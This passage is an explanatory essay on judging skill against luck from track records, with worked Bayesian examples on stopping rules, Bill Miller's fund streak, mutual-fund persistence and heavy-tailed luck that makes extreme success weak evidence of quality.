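The case is different if cheering drew him over after she had made three in a row, and he then saw her make two more. If she had been practicing all afternoon, the first three mean little, since an ordinary shooter has a 98% chance of making three in a row at some point in fifty shots. The two shots he saw after arriving count in full, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6², or about 2.6. They raise a prior of 10% to 22%. Counting all five would wrongly raise it to 54%.

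Using the results to decide when to stop watching is less of a problem than many people expect. Suppose the coach decides to watch from her first shot until she makes five in a row, and this happens on her twelfth shot, with nine successes and three misses in total. The likelihood ratio is 1.6⁹ × 0.4³, or about 4.4, the same as if he had planned to watch twelve shots. His decision to stop depended only on the shots he had seen. Given those shots, he was equally likely to stop whether she was good or ordinary, so the probability of stopping cancels from the ratio.

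If he remembered only the last five shots, however, he would have no evidence. Anyone who sometimes makes a shot will eventually make five in a row, so the likelihood ratio of the run alone is 1. The length of the wait is evidence, because an ordinary shooter needs 62 shots on average to complete a run of five, while a good one needs about 10.

There is a limit to how often a coach can be misled by watching until the evidence looks good. Suppose he stops only when the likelihood ratio reaches 10. Every sequence of shots at which he stops is at least ten times as probable from a good shooter as from an ordinary one. The probabilities of all those sequences for a good shooter add up to at most 1, so for an ordinary shooter they add up to at most 1/10. However long he watches, at least nine ordinary shooters in ten will never produce a ratio that high.

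The raw success rate has no such protection. If a coach stops after one success but allows a second shot after a miss, a 50% shooter's recorded rate will average 62.5%. Half the time her record is one out of one, a quarter of the time it is one out of two, and a quarter of the time it is zero out of two. Across many such shooters, half the shots go in, but the average rate is higher because it gives short and long records equal weight, which also biased the 1985 hot-hand study.

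Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, give two conditions for an observer to ignore the stopping rule. Each new result must be independent of the earlier ones, given the performer's quality. The decision to continue must also depend on quality only through the results so far. In their example, a researcher breaks the second condition by completing a study of fixed size and then discarding every result after the running average peaked.

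A friend who reports a streak up to its peak does the same thing. He says that the newcomer made her first five shots, but leaves out that he stopped counting there because she missed the sixth. He could identify the peak only after seeing that miss, so it has to be counted too, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 10.5 to 10.5 × 0.4, or about 4.2. If one newcomer in ten is good, the probability that she is good is 32% instead of 54%.

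The second condition can also fail when whoever designed the trial knew something about the performer. Kristensen and Parner simulated a study that would stop after five results if their average exceeded a threshold and would otherwise collect five more. The first five averaged 0.77, the study continued, and all ten averaged 0.88. An ordinary Bayesian analysis estimated the true value at 0.89. They then supposed that researchers tend to set the threshold about half a unit below the true value, because they already have some idea of it. An analyst who knew of this tendency but not the threshold could infer from the decision to continue that the threshold was probably above 0.77, and the true value therefore probably above about 1.27. This raises the estimate to 1.62, closer to the true value of 2 used to generate the data. Similarly, if a coach gives a newcomer a second trial after a poor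 first one, an observer who knows that the coach has seen her play elsewhere can count the coach's decision in her favor.

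## Does a long winning run mean less when many people were competing?

Bill Miller managed the Legg Mason Value Trust, a mutual fund that beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in every calendar year from 1991 to 2005. Admirers thought he had to be skilled, because a manager is so unlikely to win fifteen years in a row by luck. Skeptics replied that thousands of managers had been competing for decades, so one of them was likely to have such a run by luck eventually. Both arguments were about how likely luck was to produce such a streak, which is different from how likely Miller was to be skilled.

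### Where the odds came from

If a manager has an even chance of beating the market each year, the chance of fifteen wins in fifteen years is 0.5¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. Alpha Architect (2016) mentions an analyst who put the odds much longer, at 372,521 to 1, and in Zweig's interview *What's Luck Got to Do with It?* (2007) Miller himself put them at a couple of million to one. The estimates differ because they assume different chances of an ordinary fund beating the market in a given year. Michael Mauboussin, Miller's colleague at Legg Mason, used the share of funds that beat the market in each of the fifteen years, which was as low as 8% in one year, and got 1 in 2.3 million. A constant yearly chance of about 38% would give the same answer, and one of about 42.5% would give the analyst's figure.

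FT Alphaville's *Randomness & The Lesson Of Bill Miller* (2011) reports a far more extreme number, a 1 in 2.2 billion chance that a manager beats the market by luck for twelve straight years, which it attributes to a 2003 newsletter from the bank Credit Suisse First Boston. Coin flips would give 1 in 4,096. The 1 in 2.2 billion figure almost certainly comes from dice. After Miller's twelfth win, the bond manager Bill Gross remarked that anyone could theoretically roll twelve sevens in a row. Laughlin (2014), in *Luck vs. skill*, quotes Mauboussin's answer that the odds of doing so are about 1 in 2.2 billion. Two dice add up to seven one time in six, and 6¹² is 2.18 billion. The same odds would apply to a fund manager only if the manager had a one in six chance of beating the market each year.

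The physicist Leonard Mlodinow objected that all such odds apply to a manager picked in advance, at the start of 1991. In a passage that FT Alphaville reprints, he imagines 1,000 managers who each flip a coin once a year from 1991. The chance that at least one gets fifteen heads in a row is about 3%. But there were thousands of managers, and the run could have started in other years. Allowing for forty years of fund history, Mlodinow calculated a chance of almost 3 in 4 that some manager would have a run of fifteen years or more by luck. *The Triumph of the Random* (Mlodinow, 2009) gives the same figure.

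This result depends on how many managers there were and how often an ordinary one wins. Someone who flips a coin forty times has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting fifteen heads in a row, by the formula for runs in the previous section. A group would therefore need about 3,400 managers, each working all forty years, to have a 75% chance of producing such a run. Business Standard describes the group as some 6,000 managers with careers of at least 15 years, which would fit the 75% figure if those careers averaged 28 years.

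The assumption that managers have an even chance of winning each year is harder to defend. LeCompte's *Outperformance Streaks and Mutual Fund Manager Skill* summarizes a study of 5,593 large-company US funds from 1962 to 2008, which beat the S&P 500 in 38.2% of their years. This shows how often funds won, though FT Alphaville calls an ordinary manager's true chance unknowable. The table repeats Mlodinow's calculation for 3,400 forty-year careers with different chances of winning.

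| Chance of beating the market in a year | Fifteen wins by a manager named in advance | Such a run by someone in forty years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 33,000 | 75% |
| 45% | 1 in 159,000 | 27% |
| 38.2% | 1 in 1.9 million | 3% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the share of funds that won varied a lot from year to year. Still, Mlodinow's conclusion that a run like Miller's was to be expected holds only if ordinary managers win about half the time, and most evidence suggests they win less often.

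### How likely was Miller to be skilled?

Suppose that skilled managers beat the market in 70% of years and ordinary ones in 50%. A skilled manager is then about 156 times as likely as an ordinary one to win fifteen years in a row, since (0.7/0.5)¹⁵ ≈ 156. If 1 manager in 1,000 is skilled, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 13% that a manager with this record is skilled. If 1 in 100 is skilled, the probability is 61%.

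The number of competitors doesn't appear in this calculation. As in Dawid's selection paradox, it shouldn't if the observer knows the base rate, because a pool ten times as large would produce ten times as many lucky runs and ten times as many skilled ones, leaving their ratio unchanged.

A larger pool does matter if it changes the base rate of skill. Suppose only ten people in the country have the talent to win 70% of years, and all of them already manage funds. When the industry has 1,000 managers, a manager with a perfect fifteen-year record has a 61% chance of being skilled. If the industry then hires 99,000 ordinary managers, that chance falls to 1.5%.

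The likelihood ratio of 156 also depends on the assumed win rates. If ordinary managers win 38.2% of years and skilled ones 55%, the ratio is about 237, and with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that the manager is skilled is 19%.

Mauboussin disagreed with Mlodinow. TurtleTrader's *Long streaks are, and must be, a matter of extraordinary luck* quotes his view that long streaks typically indicate skill, whatever the field. If skilled managers win 70% of years and others win 50%, this is true when the streak is long enough given how rare skill is. If 1 manager in 100 is skilled, skill becomes more likely than luck after 14 straight wins, but if 1 in 1,000 is skilled, it takes 21. Even a skilled manager needs a lot of luck for a long streak, since one who wins 70% of years has only a 1 in 211 chance of winning fifteen in a row. Miller could therefore have been highly skilled and still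 have been right to tell Zweig that his streak was mostly luck.

### When nobody knows how common skill is

In practice, nobody knows what share of managers are skilled, or whether any are. The number of managers competing therefore matters, because it affects what a winning run implies about that share. Value Investing World's *Randomness and the lost lesson of Bill Miller* (2011) quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who holds that a track record is impossible to judge without knowing how many other managers tried and failed. He has a point here, though he would be wrong if the share of skilled managers were known.

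The table compares two possible industries. In one, nobody is skilled and every manager has an even chance of winning each year. In the other, 1 manager in 100 is skilled and wins 70% of years. All managers compete over the same fifteen years. The table shows how strongly a fifteen-year winning run favors the industry with skilled managers, depending on what the observer learns.

| Managers | Chance of at least one run, no skill | Chance of at least one run, 1 in 100 skilled | Likelihood ratio if at least one had the run | Likelihood ratio if exactly one had it |
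|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 54% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 99.96% | 1.05 | 0.02 |

In a pool of 1,000, learning that someone won every year favors the industry with skill by about 2.5 to 1. In a pool of 100,000, it favors that industry by only 1.05 to 1, because someone was nearly certain to have such a run with or without skill.

This also changes the probability that the winner is skilled. Suppose an observer initially considers the two industries equally likely. If he hears that at least one of 1,000 managers had the run, and someone names one who did, the probability that this manager is skilled is 44%. With 100,000 managers, it is 31%. A larger pool lowers the probability, but by much less than the contrast between 1 in 32,768 and 3 in 4 suggests.

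The last column shows that the number of successful runs can matter more than whether there were any, so an observer who looks only at the famous winner misses evidence. Among 100,000 managers, luck alone should produce about three perfect records, and the industry with skill should produce about eight. If there was only one, the evidence favors the industry without skill by 44 to 1, and the winner's chance of being skilled falls to about 1%.

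The people who quoted long odds for Miller were asking how often a manager chosen in advance would win fifteen years in a row by luck, which was a sensible question for anyone who had picked him in 1990. Mlodinow was asking how often at least one manager would do so, which matters for deciding whether the run is evidence that any managers are skilled. If his figure of 3 in 4 is right, the run is hardly any evidence, because any other explanation could make it at most 4/3 as likely as luck does. Investors deciding in 2005 whether to buy Miller's fund needed to know whether Miller himself was skilled, and for that they needed the base rate of skill among managers.

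### Counting everyone's streaks

A better way to learn about the base rate is to count the streaks in the whole industry and compare the total with the number luck would produce. Brad Barber, a finance professor whom Laughlin interviewed, explains that if 2,000 funds each have an even chance of winning every year, about 125 will win four years in a row and about two will win ten in a row.

Andrew Mauboussin and Samuel Arbesman made this comparison in 2010, in the study that LeCompte summarizes. They simulated the industry 10,000 times as if no fund had skill, using the real number of funds in each year and the real share that beat the index. The real funds had 454 streaks of five or more years, including three of at least ten, which was significantly more than the simulations produced. Adding differences in skill between funds made the simulated streaks match the real ones.

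The excess of streaks is good evidence that some funds consistently have better chances than others. It is weaker evidence of stock-picking skill, since funds also differ in their fees and the kinds of shares they buy. LeCompte reports that, according to the study, investment style is an unlikely explanation because the longest streaks lasted so long. He also notes that the study does not show investors how to predict a streak.

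In the same study, funds with a streak of at least seven years beat the index 55% of the time overall, compared with 38.2% for all funds. If the 55% includes the streaks, it overstates the difference. A fund that won seven years in a row and 38.2% of the time in the other 19 years of a 26-year history would also reach about 55%.

### How skeptical must an investor be to avoid every fund?

An investor can choose a fund without first settling whether skill exists. Baks, Metrick and Wachter, in *Should Investors Avoid All Actively Managed Mutual Funds?*, calculated how rare she must believe skill to be before she should hold no actively managed funds. They used 1,437 US equity funds that were still operating at the end of 1996, and counted only the returns under each fund's current manager, an average of 51 months. For each manager they estimated alpha, the monthly return beyond what a matching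 mix of benchmark portfolios would have earned, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Their prior divides managers into two types. Unskilled managers all have a negative alpha, because of fees, trading costs and small losses to skilled traders. Skilled managers have alphas above that level, following the upper half of a normal distribution, so small advantages are more common than large ones. To set the prior, the investor states the probability that a manager is skilled and the probability that his alpha before fees exceeds 25 basis points a month, or about 3 percentage points a year. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular manager is skilled in light of his returns, and from that his expected alpha:

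expected alpha = P(skilled) × (expected alpha if skilled) + P(unskilled) × (alpha if unskilled)

The investor should put some money in a fund if this is above zero.

Charles Albers, for example, had managed the Guardian Park Avenue fund since July 1972. His estimated alpha was 24.1 basis points a month, with a standard error of 8.6. Before seeing his returns, the investor would have expected an alpha of −12.8. If she believes that 1 manager in 100 is skilled and 1 in 1,000 has an alpha above 25 basis points, she should now expect about 13. With the same beliefs, she should expect an alpha of 17 from the best manager in the sample and 2 from the tenth best.

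Baks and colleagues found that at least one fund is worth holding for any investor who believes that more than 2 managers in 10,000 are skilled and more than 1 in 10,000 has an alpha above 25 basis points. An earlier version of the paper, *Bayesian Performance Evaluation* (1999), put the second threshold at 1 in 100,000.

A conventional significance test on the same funds seems to point the other way. The most statistically significant record was Robert Sanborn's at the Oakmark Fund, with an alpha of 92.1 basis points a month over 64 months. If his true alpha were zero, the probability of a record this extreme would be 0.00014. But if all 1,437 managers had a true alpha of zero, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would have a record as extreme as his. As in Mlodinow's argument, luck could therefore explain the best record.

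The two results are compatible, because failing to rule out luck does not show that every manager is merely lucky. Baks and colleagues point out that the test had almost no chance of detecting skill as rare as 2 in 10,000. An investor may also gain much more by picking a skilled manager than she would waste in fees and trading costs by picking an unskilled one.

They made no correction for choosing the best of 1,437 managers, since they assumed that the investor learns nothing about one manager from another's record. That is reasonable if she is sure of her base rate. If she isn't, she should use the other 1,436 records to revise it. Luck could explain the best record, which is some reason to think skill is rare. But she would have to be very confident that managers lack skill for her base rate to fall below the threshold. Someone who is 90% sure that no manager is skilled, and otherwise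 thinks 1 in 100 is, still gives each manager a 1 in 1,000 chance of being skilled, five times the threshold.

Published estimates of the share of skilled managers are higher still. CXO Advisory's *Filtering the Luck Out of Mutual Fund Performance Data* describes a study of 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006, which estimated that 0.6% had a truly positive alpha after expenses. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* reports estimates that about 20% of managers had enough skill to cover their costs in 1993, and 1.6% by 2011. Baks and colleagues doubted that the data could distinguish even a share of 0.1% from zero, so the smallest of these estimates do not show that skilled managers exist.

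The case for buying a fund is weaker than the thresholds suggest, because the calculation leaves out taxes and sales charges. Guardian Park Avenue charged new investors up to 4.5% when they bought in. At 13 basis points a month, an investor who paid the full charge would need almost three years to earn it back. Baks and colleagues also treat each manager's alpha as constant, although they recognize that it may change as a manager ages or a fund grows.

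### Miller's record beyond the fifteen wins

Miller's fifteen wins count only calendar years, which leaves out much of the evidence about him. Kiplinger's *Insights From a Superstar Manager* quotes a letter to shareholders in which he called the streak a fortunate accident of the calendar. ThinkAdvisor's *The Drunkard's Walk by Leonard Mlodinow* (2009) quotes Mlodinow as saying that Miller lost to the index in more than 30 other twelve-month periods during those years. The fifteen years contain 169 periods of twelve whole months, so he lost in roughly a fifth of them. Winning about four fifths of the time is still impressive, although the periods overlap and so contain far less information than 169 separate years would.

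The size of the wins also matters. According to Kiplinger, Miller beat the index by an average of five percentage points a year over the fifteen years, but by tiny margins in the last two. The shrinkage rule for measured results uses the average margin instead of the number of wins. With the prior strength of 25 years from the earlier example, Miller's 15-year average gets a weight of 15/40, so his estimated true advantage at the end of 2005 is about 1.9 points a year.

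The streak ended in 2006. FT Alphaville reports that over the next five years the fund lost 9% a year and ranked last among 840 funds in its category. Most of the losses came in the financial crisis. The Big Picture's *The Wyatt Earp Effect* (2013) reports that the fund lost 55% in 2008 and that Miller was performing well again by 2013.

Miller's finish, last of 840 funds, would be a surprise whether he was skilled or lucky. Mlodinow thought luck would predict the collapse, because a lucky manager has no special ability to carry over into later years, but such a manager should then do about as well as the average fund. The ranking is probably better evidence of the size of Miller's bets than of his skill. He had invested heavily in financial companies such as AIG, Bear Stearns and Freddie Mac, which all got into trouble in the same crisis, and his policy was to buy more of a stock as its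 price fell. Several of his bad results were therefore closer to one bad result, like the five investments in a single industry in the first section. FT Alphaville concludes that there is no way to tell whether he was a gifted stock-picker who made one disastrous decision or an ordinary one who had been lucky for fifteen years.

The later losses should still lower the estimate of his ability. Even if the market had stood still for those five years, he would have trailed it by 9 points a year, and his average advantage over all twenty years would be 1.5 points. With the same prior strength, the estimate of his true advantage falls from 1.9 points a year to about 0.7. The 1.9 was the right estimate under that prior, given the evidence available in 2005.

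### Do winning funds keep winning?

If skill is common and lasting, funds that do well should tend to keep doing well. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that only 4.5% of the large-company US funds ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. If every fund had an even chance each year, 6.25% would have done so.

The results are similar for top-quarter funds. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that 0.46% of US equity funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025, and that no fund specializing in mid-sized companies did. By chance alone the figure would be 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. Among 1,000 top-quarter funds, that difference would be less than one fund. In the previous year's edition, Ganti and Malinowski found that no US equity fund in the top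 quarter in December 2020 stayed there for the next four years.

These figures are evidence against widespread skill, but rare skill would barely change them. Suppose that 1 manager in 100 has a 70% chance of finishing in the top half each year, and that the others have slightly less than an even chance. About 6.4% of the funds in the top half would then stay there for four more years, compared with 6.25% if no one had any skill. The finding that no fund specializing in mid-sized companies stayed at the top is even weaker evidence. If 100 funds started in the top quarter and only luck mattered, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of them stayed there for the next four years.

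S&P Dow Jones Indices interprets the 4.5% as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck. However, independent luck would give 6.25%, so the shortfall needs another explanation. Many of the winners in 2021 may have held similar shares that then fell out of favor together.

Genuine Impact's *The Limits of Performance Persistence* concludes from the 2025 results that good performance lasts for a short time but disappears over longer periods. The *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* also finds some recent persistence among above-average funds, though few stay at the very top for long.

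A skilled manager's returns can fade even if the skill does not, because investors give successful managers more money, and larger sums are harder to invest well. During his first five years at Fidelity's Magellan fund, Peter Lynch beat his benchmark by about 2% a month before fees, on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five years his advantage was only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to over $10 billion. In dollars, his advantage rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million. Someone looking only at the percentages might have concluded that his early success was luck. Miller's success also brought in more money, and by early 2006 he was managing about $40 billion in the Value Trust and similar accounts.

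Bad performance has more lasting consequences. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Measuring the Managers* (2026) compares consecutive five-year periods and finds that, in almost every category, funds in the worst quarter of one period were the most likely to close or merge with another fund in the next. High fees probably help make poor results persist, because investors pay them every year regardless of the manager's luck.

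## Can a more extreme success be weaker evidence of quality?

In the examples so far, a better record has led to a higher estimate of quality. Ten straight successes are stronger evidence than five, and a fund manager who beats the market by 6 points a year looks better than one who beats it by 3. This pattern depends on how luck is distributed. With some distributions, a spectacular result is weaker evidence of quality than a fairly good one.

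A better result never lowers expected quality, whatever the prior, if the likelihood ratio for higher against lower quality never falls as results improve, for any two levels of quality. The economist Paul Milgrom set out this condition in 1981, though statisticians had used it since the 1950s. Shots at a basket meet it when they are independent given quality. Replacing a miss with a success multiplies the ratio for good against ordinary by 1.6/0.4, or 4, however many successes the shooter already has. But luck can break the condition if its extreme values are common enough, as Denrell and Liu point out in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*.

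### Normal luck and Cauchy luck

Suppose a performer's quality is either 0 or 1, and a result is quality plus luck. To get a result of x, a skilled performer needs luck of x − 1 and an ordinary one needs luck of x. If f is the density of luck, then

likelihood ratio = f(x − 1) / f(x)

If luck follows the standard normal distribution, this equals e raised to the power x − 1/2, which grows without limit. The Cauchy distribution also has a bell-shaped curve, but it is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the normal distribution. About 6% of Cauchy values lie more than 10 units from the center, while a standard normal value practically never does. With Cauchy luck,

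likelihood ratio = (1 + x²) / (1 + (x − 1)²)

The table compares the two, assuming that one performer in ten is skilled.

| Result | Likelihood ratio, normal luck | Probability of skill, normal luck | Likelihood ratio, Cauchy luck | Probability of skill, Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 15% | 2.00 | 18% |
| 1.6 | 3.0 | 25% | 2.62 | 23% |
| 3 | 12.2 | 58% | 2.00 | 18% |
| 5 | 90 | 91% | 1.53 | 15% |
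| 10 | 13,360 | 99.9% | 1.23 | 12% |

With Cauchy luck, the ratio peaks at about 2.6 near a result of 1.6 and then falls toward 1. A result of 10 still favors skill slightly, but less than a result of 1 does.

The results differ because the normal curve falls much faster than the Cauchy curve. To score 10, a skilled performer with a one-unit head start needs luck of 9, while an ordinary performer needs luck of 10. Normal luck of 9 is about 13,000 times as common as normal luck of 10, so the head start is an enormous advantage. Cauchy luck of 9 is only 1.23 times as common as Cauchy luck of 10. With Cauchy luck, anyone who scores 10 was probably very lucky, and ordinary performers are that lucky almost as often as skilled ones.

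Some heavy-tailed distributions are a borderline case. If luck follows the standard Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal's but much lighter than the Cauchy's, the ratio rises to 2.7 at a result of 1 and stays there. A result of 10 is then exactly as strong evidence of quality as a result of 1.

An observer rarely knows for certain how luck is distributed, and even a small doubt can make a more extreme result weaker evidence of quality. Suppose she is 99% sure that luck is normal and gives a 1% chance to its being Cauchy. Her likelihood ratio rises to about 17 at a result of 3.7, then falls to 2.6 at 5 and 1.23 at 10. Normal luck almost never produces a 10, so seeing one convinces her that luck is heavy-tailed. She would get a ratio of 13,360 at 10 only if she had ruled out heavy tails completely.

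### One extreme result or several good ones

If luck follows a Cauchy distribution, five results of 1.6 are far better evidence of quality than a single 10. If the five are independent given quality, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 120, which raises a 10% prior to 93%.

But the observer must multiply the ratios, not average the results. Suppose a performer scores 0 four times and 10 once. Each 0 has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and the 10 has a ratio of 1.23, so the full record favors "ordinary" by 13 to 1, even though the average of 2 looks like a skilled performer's. If luck were normally distributed, only the total would matter, and the same record would favor "skilled" by about 1,800 to 1. The average of five Cauchy values is as widely spread as a single one, so averaging removes none of the luck. The shrinkage rule for measured results fails here because it starts from the performer's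 average.

If five results of 1.6 all come from the same stroke of luck, they count as one result, like the fund manager's five bets on one industry. The likelihood ratio is then 2.6 instead of 120, and the probability of skill is 23% instead of 93%.

Canadian ice hockey is an example of luck that lasts for years. *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of research on luck in management, explains that youth leagues group children by age with a cut-off on January 1. A child born in January can be almost a year older than a teammate, and so tends to be bigger and stronger. Coaches are more likely to pick the older children, who then get better training, better teammates and more games. In every elite group that researchers examined, at least 40% of players were born between January and March, compared with about 25% if birthdays were evenly spread.

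A player who is selected year after year seems to have passed many separate tests, but his birthday may have helped him pass all of them. His record is still good evidence that he is a strong player now, because the extra training improved him, but it is weaker evidence of the talent he started with.

### When success breeds success

In hockey, early success brings advantages that make later success more likely. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who study management, modeled this kind of process in a 2012 paper. Players in their model play 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. A success raises the chance of succeeding in the next round and a failure lowers it. Players differ both in skill and in how strongly one round affects the next, and an observer sees only their results.

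Among five million players, average skill was highest for those with about 40 successes and declined beyond that, including for those with 50, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. Denrell explains in a summary, *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, that sustained success indicates a strong rich-get-richer process more than exceptional skill.

An extreme version of the model makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose skilled players succeed in 60% of rounds and ordinary ones in 40%. Rounds are independent given skill, except that for one player in a million, every later round repeats the first result.

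| Successes in 50 rounds | Likelihood ratio for skilled against ordinary |
|---|---|
| 30 | 58 |
| 40 | About 190,000 |
| 50 | 1.5 |

Even a skilled player has only about 8 chances in a trillion of winning 50 independent rounds. A player who wins all 50 therefore almost certainly had a first result that repeated, so the 50 successes contain no more information than the first.

The reversal occurs because the observer doesn't know which kind of game a player is in. If she knew that the first result always repeated, 50 successes would be weak evidence, but still the best possible record. The same record would be overwhelming evidence if she knew that the rounds were independent. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* acknowledges that the 2012 argument would not apply to an industry where everyone already knows that early success makes later success more likely.

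The order of results can matter too. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (2022), Denrell, Liu and Maslach associate early failure followed by success with high quality when an early success raises the chance of a later one. Suppose a skilled player's chance of success in the second round is 80% after a success and 40% after a failure, while an ordinary player's is 60% and 20%. A second-round success is then stronger evidence of skill after a failure (a likelihood ratio of 2) than after a success (1.33). Two successes may still be stronger evidence overall than a failure followed by a success.

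Denrell and Liu also tested in an experiment whether people allow for this. According to the University of Warwick, 58% of participants still thought the most successful performers were the most skilled, even with clear feedback and incentives to judge accurately. The mistake is understandable because the most successful performers usually are better than the rest. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) suggests that imitating them is a sensible habit that people carry over into settings where it fails.

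The same paper describes Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the main US singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts whose current single had reached between 22nd and 30th place had the best predicted position for their next one. For acts with a Top 20 hit, the next single was predicted to reach only about 40th to 45th. Their larger fall is striking because a hit also brings fame and promotion, which should have helped their next single. The general pattern is probably more reliable than the exact boundaries of the best range.

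The paper also cites a 2023 study by Keuschnigg and colleagues in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. This fits the model, although cognitive tests measure only part of what makes someone good at a job.

### Fifty firms and the survivors among them

Long survival is also a form of extreme success. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each equally likely to have a quality of 0 or 1. In each period, the worst-performing 10% closed and new firms with the same odds replaced them.

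In one version, each firm drew its luck once, on entering the industry, and kept it for life. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms rose steadily. With Cauchy-distributed luck, it rose at first and then fell back to almost 50%. Firms that had survived for 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived for 20. In another version, firms drew new luck every period, and the share of skilled firms rose under both distributions.

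Denrell and colleagues also analyzed an infinitely large group in which no new firms replace the losers. Applying their setup to that case gives the following shares of skilled firms among the survivors.

| Rounds survived | Normal luck, drawn once | Cauchy luck, drawn once | Cauchy luck, redrawn each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 67% | 58% |
| 20 | 86% | 59% | 67% |
| 30 | 91% | 53% | 75% |
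| 50 | 96% | 50% | 87% |

When firms keep the same Cauchy-distributed luck from round to round, the early rounds mostly remove unskilled firms, which tend to have the worst results. The unskilled firms that remain are the very lucky ones. Many of the remaining skilled firms have only middling results, because their skill protected them in the early rounds. As the standard for survival rises, those skilled firms close next. Eventually only firms with extreme luck are left, and their luck has almost nothing to do with skill.

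When firms draw new luck each round, surviving 50 rounds means passing 50 separate tests. Skill helps only a little in each test, but the small advantages add up.

Luck can cause a reversal even if it fades over time. In a further simulation, the worst 35% of firms closed each period and luck again followed a Cauchy distribution. When each surviving firm carried over 90% of its previous performance, the share of skilled firms eventually fell. When firms carried over 80%, the share rose and then leveled off. The reversal also requires the standard for survival to rise. If every firm above a fixed level of performance survives, the share of skilled firms never falls.

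The survivors' average performance keeps rising even as their average skill declines. An investor who expects a firm's existing advantages to continue may therefore have no reason to care whether they came from skill or luck. The difference matters to a competitor who wants to copy the firm's methods, or to an investor who wants to know how the firm will do in a new market, because neither can count on the same luck.

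### Popular products of middling quality

An experiment published by Salganik and colleagues in 2006 shows how much early popularity can matter. Separate groups listened to and downloaded the same 48 songs from a website, which in some conditions displayed the most popular songs at the top. One song of medium quality, according to independent ratings, became the most popular in one of eight groups because it happened to do well early.

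The relation between success and quality can also reverse in the middle of the range. Denrell and Liu modeled consumers who choose between two products and care about both quality and popularity. In their model, a product's expected quality rises with its market share, then falls, then rises again.

A simpler model shows why. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and half of all products get a 3-unit boost from early popularity. A product's success is its quality plus any boost. A product with a success of 1 has an expected quality of 0.45, because it is probably an above-average product that got no boost. A product with a success of 2 has an expected quality of −0.45, because it is probably a below-average product that got the boost. At a success of 4, expected quality is back up to 1.0. Milgrom's condition fails in this example because luck takes two widely separated values,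 not because it is heavy-tailed.

Denrell and Liu looked for the same pattern in films, measuring quality by Internet Movie Database ratings. Among action and adventure films, average ratings rose with cinema sales, then fell, then rose again. They found no dip among dramas, which open in considerably fewer cinemas and so depend less on a big launch. The contrast supports their explanation, but ratings are an imperfect measure of quality because the people rating a heavily advertised action film may differ from those rating a small one.

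An observer who can see which products got the boost can avoid the problem by comparing each product only with others that had the same advantage. In the simple model, more success then always means higher quality.

### When weaker performers take bigger risks

In the Cauchy example, a very high result is weak evidence of skill, but never evidence against it. A very high result can be evidence against skill if weaker performers have more variable results. Suppose results are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for skilled performers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary performers. A result of 1 then favors skilled over ordinary by about 2.3 to 1, while a result of 4 favors ordinary over skilled by about 6 to 1.

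Weaker performers may have a reason to take such risks. Moselle and Zeckhauser modeled people who know their own quality and want to impress a market that doesn't. When the market has no strong prior opinion of them, the good ones choose low risk and the bad ones choose high risk. In data on 2,462 firms over 24 years, better firms had less variable performance, which is consistent with the model.

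Denrell and Christina Fang studied another example, forecasting, in 2010. People who often make bold predictions are more likely than others to correctly predict an extreme event, such as a financial crisis. But they also tend to overreact to weak signals. A correct prediction of an extreme event can therefore be evidence of poor judgment.

### Which case applies?

Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* sums up Liu's view as a "more is less" effect, in which the more exceptional a performance is, the less anyone can learn from it. This does not hold as a general rule, because for many measured abilities, later performance rises steadily with earlier performance. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) summarizes decades of research suggesting that,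 among young and sub-elite performers in fields such as sport, music and chess, better early performance generally predicts better later performance. *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) found that online poker players whose earlier profits were in the top tenth later outperformed others.

These findings show that success is not all luck, but they are less informative about the very top. A reversal among the best 1 in 1,000 poker players could easily disappear in an average over the best tenth.

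Denrell and colleagues give the 100-meter dash as a case where their argument doesn't apply. Someone who usually takes 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck, but a trader with no special ability can have a spectacular year.

Whether a more extreme success is weaker evidence of quality depends on how heavy the tails of luck are compared with the tails of quality. The next table gives a performer's expected quality after one result when luck and quality each follow either a standard normal or a standard Cauchy distribution.

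| Distribution of quality | Distribution of luck | Expected quality after a result of 2.5 | Expected quality after a result of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1.25 | 5 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 1.25 | 5 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 1.75 | 9.8 |

Extreme results are poor evidence of quality only when luck has a heavier tail than quality. If the two have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any result on average, however heavy the tails. If quality has the heavier tail, an extreme result is excellent evidence, because extreme quality is more common than extreme luck.

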